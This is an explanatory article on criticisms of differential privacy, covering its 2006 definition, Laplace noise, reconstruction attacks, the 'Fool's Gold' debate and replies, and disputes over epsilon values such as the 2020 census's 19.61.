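# Criticisms of Cynthia Dwork's differential privacy from statisticians and legal scholars

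## What does differential privacy promise, and why did lawyers take it up?

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published statistic can reveal about any one person. The computer scientists Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006. Organisations usually meet the limit by adding random noise to the figures they release, as the US Census Bureau did for the 2020 census. Critics in statistics and law say that the noise spoils research and that nobody knows how much privacy to ask for. Some add that the guarantee is not the same as confidentiality in law. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department banned noise from the Bureau's statistics.

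### A goal that no useful database can meet

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a goal for publishing statistics about people. An outsider with access to the database should learn nothing about a person that the outsider could not have learned without it. Under this goal, a data holder is responsible only for what the release adds. For example, if a patient has already posted her medical history on the web, the hospital is not responsible when its statistics reveal the same facts.

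Dwork proved in *Differential Privacy* (2006) that the goal cannot be achieved. Suppose that a person's exact height is sensitive, and that a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. An outsider knows that Terry Gross, an American radio host, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The outsider can learn little from this alone, but can combine it with the database to work out Gross's exact height, even if Gross is not in the database.

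The general proof, which Dwork worked out with Moni Naor, applies to any useful release, because such a release contains something that outsiders could not have predicted. Someone who knows the data can use the coming release as a key to encrypt a secret, then pass the encrypted text around. The text is unreadable to others until the statistics appear, and then anyone who has it can read the secret. Cryptographers achieve a goal much like Dalenius's for encrypted messages because the recipient has a key and the eavesdropper doesn't, whereas researchers and snoops see the same published statistics.

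The difficulty doesn't depend on unusual background knowledge like that in the height example. In *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*, Dwork imagines someone who believes that everybody has two left feet. Learning from a database that this is wrong changes that person's beliefs about every individual, so a definition that treats any change of belief as a privacy breach would make all statistics breaches.

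### The 2006 definition

Dwork's way out was to change the comparison. Instead of asking what an outsider knows before and after the release, the definition compares the release with the one that would have come out if a single record had been different. Let M be the method of release, D and D′ any two datasets that differ in one record, and S any set of possible outputs. M is differentially private, with parameter epsilon (ε), if in every case

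P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S]

Under this definition, the data holder would have been almost as likely to publish the same result without any one person's record. The bound works in both directions because D and D′ are interchangeable. At epsilon 0.1, one person's record can make an outcome at most about 10.5% more likely; at epsilon 1, it can make an outcome up to about 2.7 times as likely. These probabilities come from the randomness in the method, not from assumptions about the data or what an adversary already knows. A method with no randomness therefore fails the test unless it publishes the same thing whatever the data.

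Two datasets can "differ in one record" in two ways. One may contain a person the other doesn't, or both may contain her but with different answers. The second definition suits a census, where everyone knows she took part and only her answers need hiding. A method that satisfies differential privacy under the first definition at some epsilon satisfies it under the second at twice that epsilon.

Differential privacy guarantees participants that adding their data to a database will have little effect on what happens to them. If an insurer consults the database before deciding whether to cover Terry Gross, the presence of Gross's record will hardly change the decision. Dwork (2011) illustrates the limit of this guarantee with a smoker called Mary, whose insurance premiums go up after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. Her premiums would have gone up even if she had stayed out of the study,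 so differential privacy, by design, does not protect her from the increase. In *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, Dwork, Smith and colleagues decline to call such an inference an attack, since the purpose of statistics is to find facts about a population.

*The Promise of Differential Privacy*, a 2011 tutorial by Dwork, states the promise more loosely, saying that a person who lets a study use her data "will not be affected, adversely or otherwise". The formula allows a small effect, or a larger one when epsilon is large. A hasty reader could also wrongly take the sentence to cover Mary's premiums. Groups get less protection than individuals. The factor for c people together is e^(cε), so a household of five at epsilon 1 has a bound of about 148, which gives them very little protection.

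Credit for differential privacy belongs to Dwork, McSherry and two colleagues, who wrote the 2006 conference paper *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*. The paper called the property "ε-indistinguishability". Michael Schroeder suggested the present name, which first appeared in a paper Dwork wrote alone that year. Dwork became the idea's best-known advocate and often gets sole credit. A blog on theoretical computer science made this mistake and apologised a day later in *Still A Brilliant Idea* (2015), which names all four.

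### One count, worked through

Suppose a researcher asks a clinic how many of its patients have diabetes, and the true answer is 100. Adding or removing one patient changes that number by at most 1. This maximum change is called the query's sensitivity. The Laplace mechanism adds a random number to the answer, drawn from a Laplace distribution, which is a symmetric curve with a sharp peak at zero. The distribution's scale is the sensitivity divided by epsilon (ε), which is 1/ε in this example.

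This works because the curve falls by a factor of e^ε for each unit of distance from its peak. With 100 diabetic patients, the possible answers spread out around 100, and with one more, they spread out around 101. So at any published value, the heights of the two curves differ by at most a factor of e^ε, as the definition requires.

The chance that the noise exceeds t in either direction is e^(−εt). Setting this to 5% gives t = ln 20 / ε, or almost exactly 3/ε. At epsilon 1 the clinic's answer falls between 97 and 103 in 95% of cases, and at epsilon 0.1 between 70 and 130. The noise doesn't depend on the size of the database, so an error of 30 that would be serious in a count of 100 is negligible in a count of a million.

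Privacy losses add up, so two answers at epsilon 1 each amount to a release at epsilon 2, whether the questions are different or the same one twice. Repeated questions must count toward the total because a researcher could otherwise ask the same one many times and average the noise away. A data holder can therefore fix a total in advance, called the privacy budget, and stop answering when the questions have used it up. If ten counts share a total budget of 1 equally, each gets 0.1 and carries the ±30 error. Losses also add up across institutions. If two hospitals each publish at epsilon 1, a patient of both has a combined bound of 2, even if neither hospital knew of the other's release.

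In a table of patients by age band, each patient is counted in only one cell, so adding or removing a patient changes one cell by 1. The clinic can therefore publish the whole table with the same privacy loss as a single count.

A weaker form of the definition adds a small allowance, delta (δ), to the right-hand side of the inequality, so that the epsilon bound may fail on rare outputs. In return, privacy losses can build up more slowly over many queries. But if a dataset holds a million people and delta is one in a million, a method that publishes one randomly chosen person's full record satisfies the definition, even with epsilon at zero. In the journal version of the founding paper, Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2016) reject such a "lottery" and want delta much smaller than one divided by the number of people.

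### Why approximate answers can still give people away

A hospital can't protect its patients' privacy just by refusing questions about small groups. Dwork's *A Firm Foundation* shows why with two questions about large ones. The first is how many patients carry the sickle cell trait, and the second is how many patients not named X carry it. Subtracting the second answer from the first reveals Mr X's status. Adding noise to the answers would blur the difference, but the hospital would need to know how much noise is enough.

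*Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (Dinur and Nissim, 2003) started the field. It describes a database that holds one secret bit for each of n people, such as whether each has HIV. An attacker may ask how many 1s there are in any subset of the people, and each answer may be off by up to E. The attacker asks about every subset, then checks every possible list of n bits and discards any list whose count for some subset differs from the answer by more than E.

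The true list survives, so at least one list remains, and any list that remains must be close to the true one. Among the people whose real bit is 0, the true count is zero, so the answer was at most E and a surviving list can have at most 2E ones. By the same argument, a surviving list can have at most 2E zeros among the people whose real bit is 1, so the attacker's list is wrong about at most 4E people in total. Even if every answer is off by as much as 5% of the database, the attacker still recovers at least 80% of the secrets.

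Nobody could run this attack on a real database, since even a hundred people have more than 10^30 subsets. The second attack is more worrying because it needs only ordinary optimisation software and on the order of n·log²n random subsets. It succeeds when the errors are well below the square root of n. That threshold is also roughly the size of sampling error, the amount by which a random sample of n people would miss the population figure anyway. So noise that a statistician would consider negligible is too little to protect people if the attacker gets enough answers. But later work by Dinur, Nissim and Dwork showed that when the number of questions stays well below n, noise smaller than sampling error can protect them.

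Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020), in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, write that this discovery led directly to the definition of differential privacy. They also explain why preventing reconstruction would not have been a strong enough goal. A data holder could discard a random half of the records and compute all its results from the rest. No attacker could then recover three quarters of the secrets, but the release might still expose everyone in the half that was kept.

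### The lawyers' problem

Lawyers came to the subject through a different kind of attack, which identified people in records stripped of their names. American privacy law relies heavily on removing such identifying details. Under the federal health privacy rules, for instance, a hospital may share patient data after removing eighteen kinds of identifier. In the 1990s Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, matched nameless hospital records of Massachusetts state workers against the voter roll and found those of the governor, William Weld. Other researchers later identified several Netflix customers in a supposedly anonymous file of film ratings by comparing it with reviews on a public website.

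In *Broken Promises of Privacy* (2010), the legal scholar Paul Ohm concluded that anonymisation had failed and that the laws built on it were in trouble. He feared that linked records would give everyone a "database of ruin", a file of private facts that could do them real harm. He did not think differential privacy would solve this. He found it inflexible and expensive, and thought it reduced the data's usefulness too much.

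Chin and Klinefelter (2012), in *Differential Privacy as a Response to the Reidentification Threat*, thought that Ohm had given up on differential privacy too early. It appeals to lawyers because it doesn't require guessing which facts someone will be able to look up in the future, as a rule that lists identifiers does. Few legal scholars had proposed it, and the standing objection was that noisy data would be useless. Chin and Klinefelter responded with the example of a business that seemed to be thriving while using it.

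Facebook let any would-be advertiser enter a set of characteristics and see roughly how many users matched. The figures were multiples of 20, but rounding alone could not explain all of them. Among users in North Carolina with an interest in Alzheimer's disease, Facebook reported 340 aged fifty, 320 aged fifty-one, and 620 aged fifty or fifty-one. If Facebook had only rounded to the nearest 20, the last figure would have been at least 640.

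Chin and Klinefelter ran 32,670 such queries, combining 363 medical topics with 90 age ranges, and repeated each at least five times. About 98% of the queries gave the same answer all five times, compared with the roughly 41% expected if Facebook had added fresh noise each time. They inferred that Facebook stored its answers for a while, which stops anyone from averaging the noise away. They then compared the gaps between parts and whole, in 850 cases where the two did not have to match, with the gaps that rounding plus Laplace noise would produce. The best fit was at epsilon 0.181, which means one user could change the probability of an answer by up to about 20%.

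They concluded only that Facebook's answers were not improbable if it was using Laplace noise, which does not show that it was. Even that conclusion may be too strong. Their goodness-of-fit test gave a p-value of 0.137, above the usual 0.05 cut-off, but they treated the hypothesis as fixed in advance when they had chosen epsilon to suit the data. The standard correction for one fitted parameter lowers the p-value to about 0.07. If the rounding rule counts as a second fitted parameter, the p-value is about 0.03, and the test rejects the hypothesis.

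The 0.181 also applies only to a single answer, and under the addition rule the total grows with each further answer. The age ranges came in four widths, so each user fell into four ranges for every topic that matched. A user with five of the listed interests would have had a total epsilon of about 3.6 after one pass through the list. Chin and Klinefelter acknowledge that the guarantee weakens over a long series of queries and suggest that Facebook could cap the number of queries, though it had not capped theirs.

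Their legal proposal was fairly modest. Courts and regulators could treat differential privacy as a best practice, or as evidence that a company had kept its promise not to identify people, especially where the law sets a general standard rather than listing fields to delete. They limited the proposal to large databases with a serious risk of re-identification, and to uses that can tolerate some distortion and don't involve studying outliers or networks of relationships. The possible range of answers also has to be known beforehand. A count easily meets this condition, but with incomes or hospital bills, one person's extreme value can change the answer enormously, and the noise has to be large enough to hide that change.

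They conceded that medical research might often fall outside these limits. Their evidence of usefulness was mostly that advertisers kept paying, which they noted might only mean that advertisers had no better option. Their footnotes already cite critics of differential privacy. Rathindra Sarathy and Krishnamurty Muralidhar had argued in 2011 that Laplace noise on numerical data sacrifices privacy, usefulness or both, and Jane Yakowitz had written that re-identification is rare and that noise does more harm than it prevents. In 2014 Yakowitz, by then publishing as Jane Bambauer, wrote "Fool's Gold" with Sarathy and Muralidhar.

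## Does the added noise make data useless for research?

In *Fool's Gold*, Bambauer, Muralidhar and Sarathy warn policymakers that adopting differential privacy as the gold standard would be "a disastrous mistake". They open with an internist who queries a medical database and gets back a table with noise in every cell. Even an internist who knows the distribution of the noise, they write, "has no hope of interpreting the response". They describe worse results from other analyses, including average incomes in the negative millions and correlations well above 1, the maximum possible. They conclude that the technique will usually produce "either very wrong research results or very useless privacy protections".

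These critics accept that differential privacy suits a narrow set of research uses, and want data holders to use other techniques for the rest. The dispute is about how narrow that set is. Whether the noisy counts are useful to the internist, for example, depends on their size. With the clinic's ±30 error at epsilon 0.1, an answer of 400 means the true number is probably between 370 and 430. An answer of 4 could mean anything from 0 to 34, a range too wide to help someone studying a rare disease.

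### Where the negative millions come from

Two of the three critics, Sarathy and Muralidhar, had made the technical case earlier in *Evaluating Laplace Noise Addition to Satisfy Differential Privacy for Numeric Data* (2011). They pointed out that most illustrations of the Laplace mechanism used counts. Before adding noise to a total of insurance claims, however, a data holder has to decide how large a claim could possibly be, and nobody knows. For incomes, they chose a maximum of $1 billion because some hedge fund managers earned that much.

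They applied this limit to Whitley County, Kentucky, where 12,685 people had an average income of $16,708. At epsilon 1, the noisy average would be within $10,000 of the true average less than 12% of the time. At epsilon 0.1, it would be that close only about 1% of the time, and roughly one answer in seven would be below minus $1 million.

For the whole United States, they found the opposite fault, that the noise was too small to protect privacy. The average covers 143 million people, so the noise at epsilon 0.1 rarely exceeds about $300. They imagine an intruder who knows that a Mr Gold Sack earns $5 million more than the average American and uses the published average to work out his income almost exactly. But, as with Terry Gross's height, the leak doesn't come from his record, because leaving him out of the data would move the national average by less than four cents. Of the two results,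 only the one for Whitley County is a serious criticism.

For a smaller example, suppose 1,000 people have an average income of $60,000, and the data holder wants to publish the average at epsilon 0.5. If incomes can go up to $1 billion, one person can move the average by $1 million, so the noise has a scale of $2 million. The published average is negative nearly half the time, and below minus $1 million about 29% of the time.

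Suppose the data holder counts every income above $500,000 as $500,000. One person can then move the average by only $500. The scale of the noise falls to $1,000, and 95% of answers lie within about $3,000 of the capped average. If incomes have a standard deviation of $60,000, a random sample of 1,000 people has a standard error of about $1,900 even without the noise, somewhat more than the noise adds.

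Sarathy and Muralidhar considered capping but rejected it because they thought it defeats the purpose of differential privacy, which is to protect extreme values while still giving meaningful answers. But the cap doesn't weaken anyone's protection, since a billionaire counted as earning $500,000 is as well hidden as everyone else. It does make the data less accurate about the rich. If one of the 1,000 people earns $5 million, the cap lowers the average by $4,500, which is usually more than the noise changes it, and a researcher who studies inequality could hardly accept that. The data holder also has to choose the cap from outside knowledge or use part of the privacy budget to find a good one.

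The critics are right that the mechanism needs a limit that the data may not supply, and that a careless choice of limit ruins the result. But as the defenders correctly point out, the answers in the negative millions come from that choice, and a different limit gives a usable answer at the same epsilon. In Whitley County, a $500,000 cap would cut the noise scale at epsilon 0.1 from about $788,000 to $394.

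A correlation above 1 can arise in a similar way. If 999 people have the same values on two variables and one person differs, that person alone determines whether the correlation is 1 or −1. The sensitivity is therefore 2 however large the dataset, and at epsilon 1 the noise will often push the answer out of range. Researchers usually avoid this by adding noise to five sums (of each variable, of their squares and of their product) and calculating the correlation from those, because one person has little influence on any of the sums. With 10,000 people, values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a total epsilon of 1 split equally over the sums, the correlation would typically be off by about 0.01.

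Sarathy and Muralidhar also tested repeated questions. They made up 50 numbers between 0 and 1 and supposed that an intruder knew 49 of them. The intruder asked for the sum of the unknown number and each known one, with epsilon set to 1 for each query, then subtracted the known numbers and averaged the results. This gave an estimate of 0.973, when the true value was 0.970. The addition rule predicts this result, since 49 queries at epsilon 1 have a total epsilon of 49, which is too high to protect anyone. When they increased the noise with each question to compensate, only 5 of the 49 answers fell between 0 and 2, where every true sum must lie.

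This accurately shows how quickly a budget runs out, but asking about the numbers two at a time is about the most wasteful way to use it. A single query for the total of all 50, which is about 26, would have had an error under 3 in 95% of cases at epsilon 1. The intruder would have learned almost nothing about the missing number from it.

### The replies to "Fool's Gold"

Sarathy and Muralidhar ended their 2011 paper by saying that they were not necessarily criticising differential privacy as a standard, only Laplace noise as a way of meeting it. Anand Sarwate, an engineer who works on private data analysis, complained in *An exercise in careful misreading* (2014) that *Fool's Gold* overlooked this distinction and judged the whole idea by one mechanism, which adds noise to finished answers. He mentioned propose-test-release as one of the methods it ignored. The data holder first checks, privately,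 whether the real data are far from any dataset in which one person could change the answer a lot, and if they are, adds only a little noise.

Sarwate called the internist passage technically true but misleading, because anyone who knows the distribution of the noise can put bounds on the error. But Sarwate also accepted that differential privacy is a poor fit for a legal standard that demands more than a probabilistic guarantee, and that it is probably not the best solution to every data-sharing problem. Bambauer and colleagues, arguing the other side, had conceded something close to this.

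The commenters under Sarwate's post were harsher. Two pointed out that the article stressed the 2^n queries in the first version of Dinur and Nissim's attack and overlooked the efficient second version. Others said that it barely mentioned the weaker definition with delta. A commenter called Thomas wrote that, with Laplace noise, the strict definition allows on the order of εn counting queries and the weaker one on the order of (εn)²/log(1/δ). For 1,000 people, an epsilon of 1 and a delta of one in ten billion, that is 1,000 queries against roughly 43,000, ignoring constants.

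Some commenters sided with the critics. One thought a privacy budget was highly impractical and had seen nothing that got around the problem. When a commenter called Moritz answered that Google was using differential privacy at scale, someone else replied that Google used it for a very unimportant task and would never use it for advertising. Another commenter, who said they worked with a large amount of sensitive medical data, had yet to find a paper showing how the choice of parameters affects actual results and whether researchers in the field would accept those results. Someone trying to apply the method to neuroscience data replied that it was still unclear whether they could get meaningful values of epsilon.

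McSherry, one of the four inventors of differential privacy, answered the critics in a blog post on 3 February 2016 that questioned their mathematics and their honesty. Three days later he posted a hands-on introduction to differential privacy. Dwork does not seem to have published a reply, but a commenter who knew Rathindra Sarathy reports that she answered an email very briefly, with a link to McSherry's introduction.

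*Denying the Service of a Differentially Private Database* (2016), a post on the blog Three-Toed Sloth, describes a user who asks a few real questions and then deliberately floods the server with pointless ones until the privacy budget is gone and nobody else can use the data. The owner could keep the server running indefinitely by giving each query a smaller share of the budget than the one before. But if the shares are inversely proportional to the square of the query's position in the sequence and add up to an epsilon of 1, the hundredth query gets about 0.00006, and a simple count could be wrong by 49,000. The owner can avoid the attack by publishing one set of noisy tables and answering no further queries.

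### The loss that no mechanism can avoid

Sarwate's objection leaves open how much better the better mechanisms can be. Larry Wasserman's notes on differential privacy, written in 2017 or later, report a bound that Barber and Duchi found in 2014. Each of n people has d variables, all between 0 and 1, and a researcher wants to estimate the d averages. Without privacy, the expected squared error is of order d/n. Any method that satisfies the strict definition has an error of at least the order of

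d/n · [1 + d²/(n·ε²)]

The second term in the brackets is the proportional increase in squared error caused by privacy. Ignoring constants, with 10 variables and epsilon at 1, it equals 1 when n is 100, so privacy doubles the squared error. When n is 10,000, privacy adds 1%. At that sample size, either lowering epsilon to 0.1 or raising the number of variables to 100 makes privacy double the error again. The statistician Wasserman calls the increase quite steep. It is steep for a small clinical study with many measurements, but it hardly matters for a national survey that needs a handful of averages.

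Wasserman thinks statisticians have been less enthusiastic about differential privacy than computer scientists largely because the theory relies so much on queries to a curator. Analysts need the whole dataset to look at the data, fit a model, test the fit and make predictions. A data holder can release a private version of a whole dataset, but accuracy usually suffers. One way to do this is the exponential mechanism, which picks a synthetic dataset at random and heavily favours those that resemble the real one. Wasserman and Zhou studied a version in which the error shrinks like n^(−1/3) as the sample size n grows, while ordinary sampling error shrinks like n^(−1/2). Ignoring constants, this version needs data from a million people to match the accuracy of an ordinary sample of ten thousand.

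A noisy histogram can do better. The data holder divides the range of the data into cells, adds Laplace noise to the count in each, sets negative counts to zero and draws synthetic records from the result. If the underlying distribution is smooth enough, the error shrinks as fast as it would without privacy. But Wasserman warns that many datasets consist mostly of empty cells, which the noise fills in. At epsilon 1, the noise would add about 10,000 fictitious people to a table with 10,000 empty cells. Clusters and gaps in the data, which may be what the researcher was looking for, largely disappear.

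### Small groups and biased tables

Norman Matloff, who has worked on data privacy since at least the 1990s, goes further than Wasserman. In *What's Not What in Differential Privacy*, a post on the blog Mad (Data) Scientist, he argues that the privacy guarantee itself fails for questions about subgroups. Suppose a company has just one female electrical engineer, and an intruder wants to know her salary. The intruder could subtract the total salary of the male electrical engineers from the total for all electrical engineers, as in the sickle cell example. According to Matloff, the noise on these answers is small once the data holder divides by the number of employees, so the intruder could still estimate her salary.

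This argument fails. Suppose the company has 1,000 employees, salaries are counted only up to $500,000, and each query has an epsilon of 1. If the data holder publishes the totals divided by 1,000, the noise has a scale of only $500. But to recover the engineer's salary, the intruder has to multiply the difference between the answers by 1,000, which also raises the scale of the noise in each answer to $500,000, enough to hide an $80,000 salary.

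The remaining objection is that the data become less useful, because an honest researcher can't learn much about such a small group either. At epsilon 1, the average salary of 100 women at the same company would have noise of scale $5,000, even if the researcher already knew the group's size. The error would be under $15,000 in 95% of cases, but that range is too wide for most studies of pay.

Two of Matloff's other complaints are stronger. First, older methods let an agency perturb a dataset once, after which users can run any analysis they like on it, but differential privacy often requires someone to develop a private version of each statistical technique. Second, noise can bias results as well as make them less precise. Random error in a variable weakens its apparent relationship with other variables, so correlations and regression coefficients come out too close to zero. Correcting negative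 counts in a table can introduce further bias. Matloff notes that classical noise addition also weakens relationships, so it has no advantage over differential privacy in this respect.

### Working with noisy data

An analyst can correct much of this bias if the data holder discloses how it generated the noise. Suppose a researcher regresses turnout on a noisy count with an observed variance of 6 and a documented noise variance of 2. The real variance is then about 4, so the estimated slope is about two thirds of what it should be. Multiplying the slope by 1.5 corrects the bias but also increases the standard error, because the correction can't recover information that the noise removed.

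The political scientist Gary King and co-authors have worked this out for realistic cases. One was a Facebook dataset of shared web links, which the company released to social scientists with differential privacy. Francis (2020), in *Dear Differential Privacy, Put Up or Shut Up*, complained that the data then available to researchers lacked user demographics, and Facebook released a new dataset a month later. King's methods for the Facebook data adapt older corrections for measurement error and give valid regression estimates with suitably wider margins of error. A companion paper, *Statistically Valid Inferences from Privacy Protected Data* (2023), deals with researchers who query a private server. Its method corrects the bias that comes from limiting extreme values, the problem with the capped incomes above, and works with a wide range of statistical methods. This partly answers Matloff's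 complaint about needing a new technique for every analysis. A 2025 sequel to the Facebook paper extends the corrections to nonlinear transformations of the data.

Ordinary analysts may not be able to use such corrections. In *Having Confidence in My Confidence Intervals*, Triedman, Jayshree Sarathy and colleagues (2025) watched 15 people with data science experience analyze Wikipedia page views. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, publishes daily page views by country in two privacy-protected versions. One rounds each count up to the next 100 and leaves out any page with 1,000 views or fewer from that country. The other, published since 2023, uses differential privacy. The researchers wrote documentation for both versions and revised it with help from five experts.

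The participants found rounding easier to understand and had no trouble using the simple error figures in the documentation. They struggled mostly when combining several noisy numbers and estimating the result's uncertainty. Independent noise partly cancels, so if each count has an error with a standard deviation of 50, the total of 100 counts has one of 500, not 5,000. Errors from rounding up don't cancel; they add about 50 views to each count on average, or roughly 5,000 to the total, and nobody can tell how many views the omitted pages had. Participants were better at designing simulations to measure uncertainty in the differentially private data, because they knew what kind of noise to simulate.

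The study had only fifteen participants, who were experienced analysts and had documentation written for the purpose. Earlier work that Triedman and colleagues cite is less encouraging. Economists in one survey had little tolerance for error caused by privacy protection. In another study, analysts who could only send queries to a private system struggled to interpret the answers because they had no raw data to check them against. This is consistent with Wasserman's account of real data analysis. Triedman and colleagues recommend tools that compute confidence intervals automatically and track uncertainty through later steps of an analysis.

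Several participants also noticed that the differentially private version was more useful than the rounded one and wrongly concluded that it must protect readers less.

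## What does epsilon tell us about privacy, and who should set it?

The strength of differential privacy's protection depends on epsilon, but the definition doesn't set its value. An organisation that finds its results too noisy can raise epsilon until they are useful and still call them differentially private. This is the other half of the dilemma in *Fool's Gold*, where useful results may come with privacy protection too weak to matter. Several organisations have used values so large that critics call the guarantee empty.

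### Epsilon as a limit on betting odds

Suppose an attacker knows every record in a database except one, and thinks there is a 1% chance that the remaining person has HIV, which is odds of 1 to 99. The data holder then publishes a statistic. The attacker multiplies the odds by how many times likelier that statistic is if the person has HIV than if she doesn't. Differential privacy caps this factor at e^ε, because the two possibilities correspond to datasets that differ in one record. At an epsilon of 1, the odds can rise to about 1 to 36, which is a probability of about 2.7%.

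| Epsilon | Largest factor | A 1% suspicion can reach | A 50% suspicion can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 6.9% | 88% |
| 6 | 400 | 80% | 99.8% |
| 14 | 1.2 million | 99.99% | over 99.999% |
| 19.61 | 330 million | over 99.999% | over 99.999% |

An attacker who knows less can change their beliefs more, because they also learn about the population from the statistic, as in the case of Mary the smoker. The useful comparison is then between what the attacker believes and what they would have believed if the person had stayed out of the data. *Differential Privacy: A Primer for a Non-Technical Audience* (Wood, Altman and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of Gertrude, who is 65 and has a $100,000 life insurance policy. Even if she doesn't take part in a medical study, its results would lead her insurer to put her chance of dying within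 a year at 2% and her premium at $2,000. If she takes part, her own tests will suggest a 50% chance. But if the researchers publish only differentially private results at epsilon 0.01, her premium can rise to $2,020 at most.

Wood and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, an epsilon between about 0.001 and 1. The top of that range is not especially safe for Gertrude. At epsilon 1, the 2% could become 5.26%, and her premium could rise by more than $3,000.

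### Large values in practice

Apple reportedly used an epsilon of 6 in its desktop operating system, 14 in iOS 10, and 43 in some test versions. Google used values up to 9 in RAPPOR, its system for collecting statistics from Chrome users. These figures come from *The Limits of Differential Privacy*, an opinion article in *Communications of the ACM* by critics associated with the UNESCO Chair in Data Privacy. The article also cites McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, as saying that values as high as 14 are pointless.

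The critics blame the large epsilon values on using differential privacy for something it was not designed to do. Noise in a count of a million people only has to hide one person's effect on the total. When a company collects a separate record from each user, the noise has to hide the whole record, and an epsilon of 1 or less leaves little useful information.

They consider the companies' accounting even worse than the epsilon values. Apple added up privacy losses within a day but reset the total each day. At an epsilon of 14 a day, a user's total would be 420 after a month. Google added up losses only for answers that had not changed since the previous collection, although a changed answer still concerns the same person.

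Machine learning has a similar problem. In one experiment that the critics cite, a program classified 86% of small photographs correctly without privacy protection, 73% at epsilon 8 and 67% at epsilon 2. Even those values of epsilon relied on the weaker definition with delta, and the critics complain that delta was about one divided by the number of records, which is large enough to permit the "lottery" described earlier. But the program was trained by adding Gaussian noise and never runs such a lottery, so this objection applies only to what the definition allows.

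A large epsilon doesn't prove that a release exposes anyone, because epsilon is only an upper limit on privacy loss. *Differential Privacy in Practice* (Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan, 2019) imagines a database of people's flossing habits. One program publishes everyone's name and whether they floss, and another publishes only the exact number who floss. Both have an infinite epsilon, but hardly anyone would consider them equally harmful. The paper argues that small epsilons all mean much the same thing, but that a large one means little until someone examines the method behind it.

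### The census's 19.61

The Census Bureau announced an epsilon of 19.61 for the 2020 census tables that states use to redraw electoral districts. Read as a limit on how much an attacker's odds can rise, this allows an increase by a factor of roughly 330 million, which is no practical limit. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (Terada, Ito and colleagues, 2026) argues that the figure makes the Bureau's protection look much weaker than it was.

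The Bureau drew its noise from a version of the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. With this noise, unlike Laplace noise, the factor by which one record can change an output's probability keeps growing with distance from the centre, so no finite epsilon covers every possible output. The Bureau therefore used a related definition, zero-concentrated differential privacy, whose parameter, rho (ρ), limits the privacy loss across all outputs together. Rho was about 2.63 for the redistricting tables. The Bureau converted rho into an epsilon and a delta for reporting, with delta set at one in ten billion.

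That choice of delta produces the large number. If we treat the noise as ordinary Gaussian noise and suppose the attacker's suspicion is correct, the typical release multiplies the odds by about 14, and one release in twenty multiplies them by 600 or more. A ceiling on this multiplier that only one release in ten billion exceeds has to be near e^17. The reported epsilon describes an extremely unlucky draw of the noise, and someone who sees only epsilon and delta can't tell that ordinary draws leak far less.

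Part of the 19.61 also results from the order in which the Bureau did the calculation. It converted the guarantees for people and for housing units separately, got 17.14 and 2.47, and announced the sum. Combining the two guarantees before converting gives 17.44, which appears in the Bureau's own budget document.

Terada and colleagues compare guarantees by how well an attacker could tell which of two possible records a person has. If the attacker may raise a false alarm at most 1% of the time, the Bureau's original guarantee lets them detect the suspected record at most 70% of the time. An ordinary guarantee with an epsilon of 4.25 gives the same limit, so Terada and colleagues call 4.25 the equivalent value. The equivalent is 2.94 when the false alarm limit is 5%, and 3.18 when it is 10%. The published pair would allow a detection rate above 99.9999% at the 1% limit.

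This is a good reason to stop quoting 19.61 as proof that the census had no real privacy protection. But 4.25 is still not a small epsilon. An alarm in the 1% test could raise an attacker's suspicion from 1% to about 41%, though only if the attacker already knew everyone else's record. The calculation also leaves out what people could learn from figures the Bureau published without noise, such as each state's total population.

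### Methods for choosing a value

An early attempt to derive epsilon from something more concrete came from Hsu, Gaboardi and colleagues (2014), in *Differential Privacy: An Economic Method for Choosing Epsilon*. They noted that researchers had been testing algorithms with values from 0.01 to 7, often without giving a reason. In their model, a researcher needs a certain accuracy and has a fixed budget, and participants want payment for the risk of joining. Let E be the cost in dollars that a person expects from the study even if she stays out. Joining adds at most (e^ε − 1)·E to that cost, so N participants can be paid in full if

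(e^ε − 1) · E · N ≤ budget

Suppose a researcher has $30,000 and wants to estimate the share of people with some trait to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. About 20,000 participants and an epsilon of 0.0083 are enough. If the participants are smokers, they may fear that their health insurer will find out and charge them $1,274 more a year. If they think there is a 20% chance of this even without taking part, their expected loss, E, is about $255. Paying each participant the required $2.13 or so would take roughly $42,000. That is over budget, and so is every other combination of epsilon and sample size that is accurate enough. In a study of film ratings, the participants fear a one in ten thousand chance of losing $2,500, so E is 25 cents and the study can easily go ahead.

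For a larger study of film ratings, with 10,000 questions and a budget of $2 million, an epsilon of 2.3 is acceptable under the model, with 870,000 participants paid about $2.20 each. The acceptable epsilons for the two studies differ by a factor of nearly 300. This isn't inconsistent, because the studies differ, but it shows how much depends on E, which rests on guesses about how likely people think a leak is. The model also assumes that participants are paid and can refuse, neither of which is true of a census.

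Jerome Reiter, a statistician at Duke University, starts with the risk that a data holder is willing to accept. Pathiraja and Reiter (2026), in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*, compare an attacker's odds of learning a secret about someone who is in the data with the odds if that person is not. The data holder decides how much the release may increase this ratio. They use the version of the definition in which a record is added or removed, so the cap on the increase is e^(2ε), and a tolerated increase of B gives

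ε = ½ · ln B

A data holder that tolerates a doubling must keep epsilon at or below 0.347. If it tolerates a fivefold increase, the limit is 0.805.

Their example uses a genetic study of Crohn's disease with 1,095 participants. About half of them had the disease, compared with roughly one person in 800 in the population. An attacker who knows these figures gives a participant even odds of having the disease and a non-participant odds of about 1 to 800. The ratio between these odds is already about 800 before any results are published, and the data holder tolerates a further fivefold increase. A second attacker doesn't know how rare the disease is and gives everyone even odds, and here the data holder tolerates only a doubling of the ratio. Since the data holder can't know which attacker it will face, it uses the smaller of the two resulting epsilons, 0.347.

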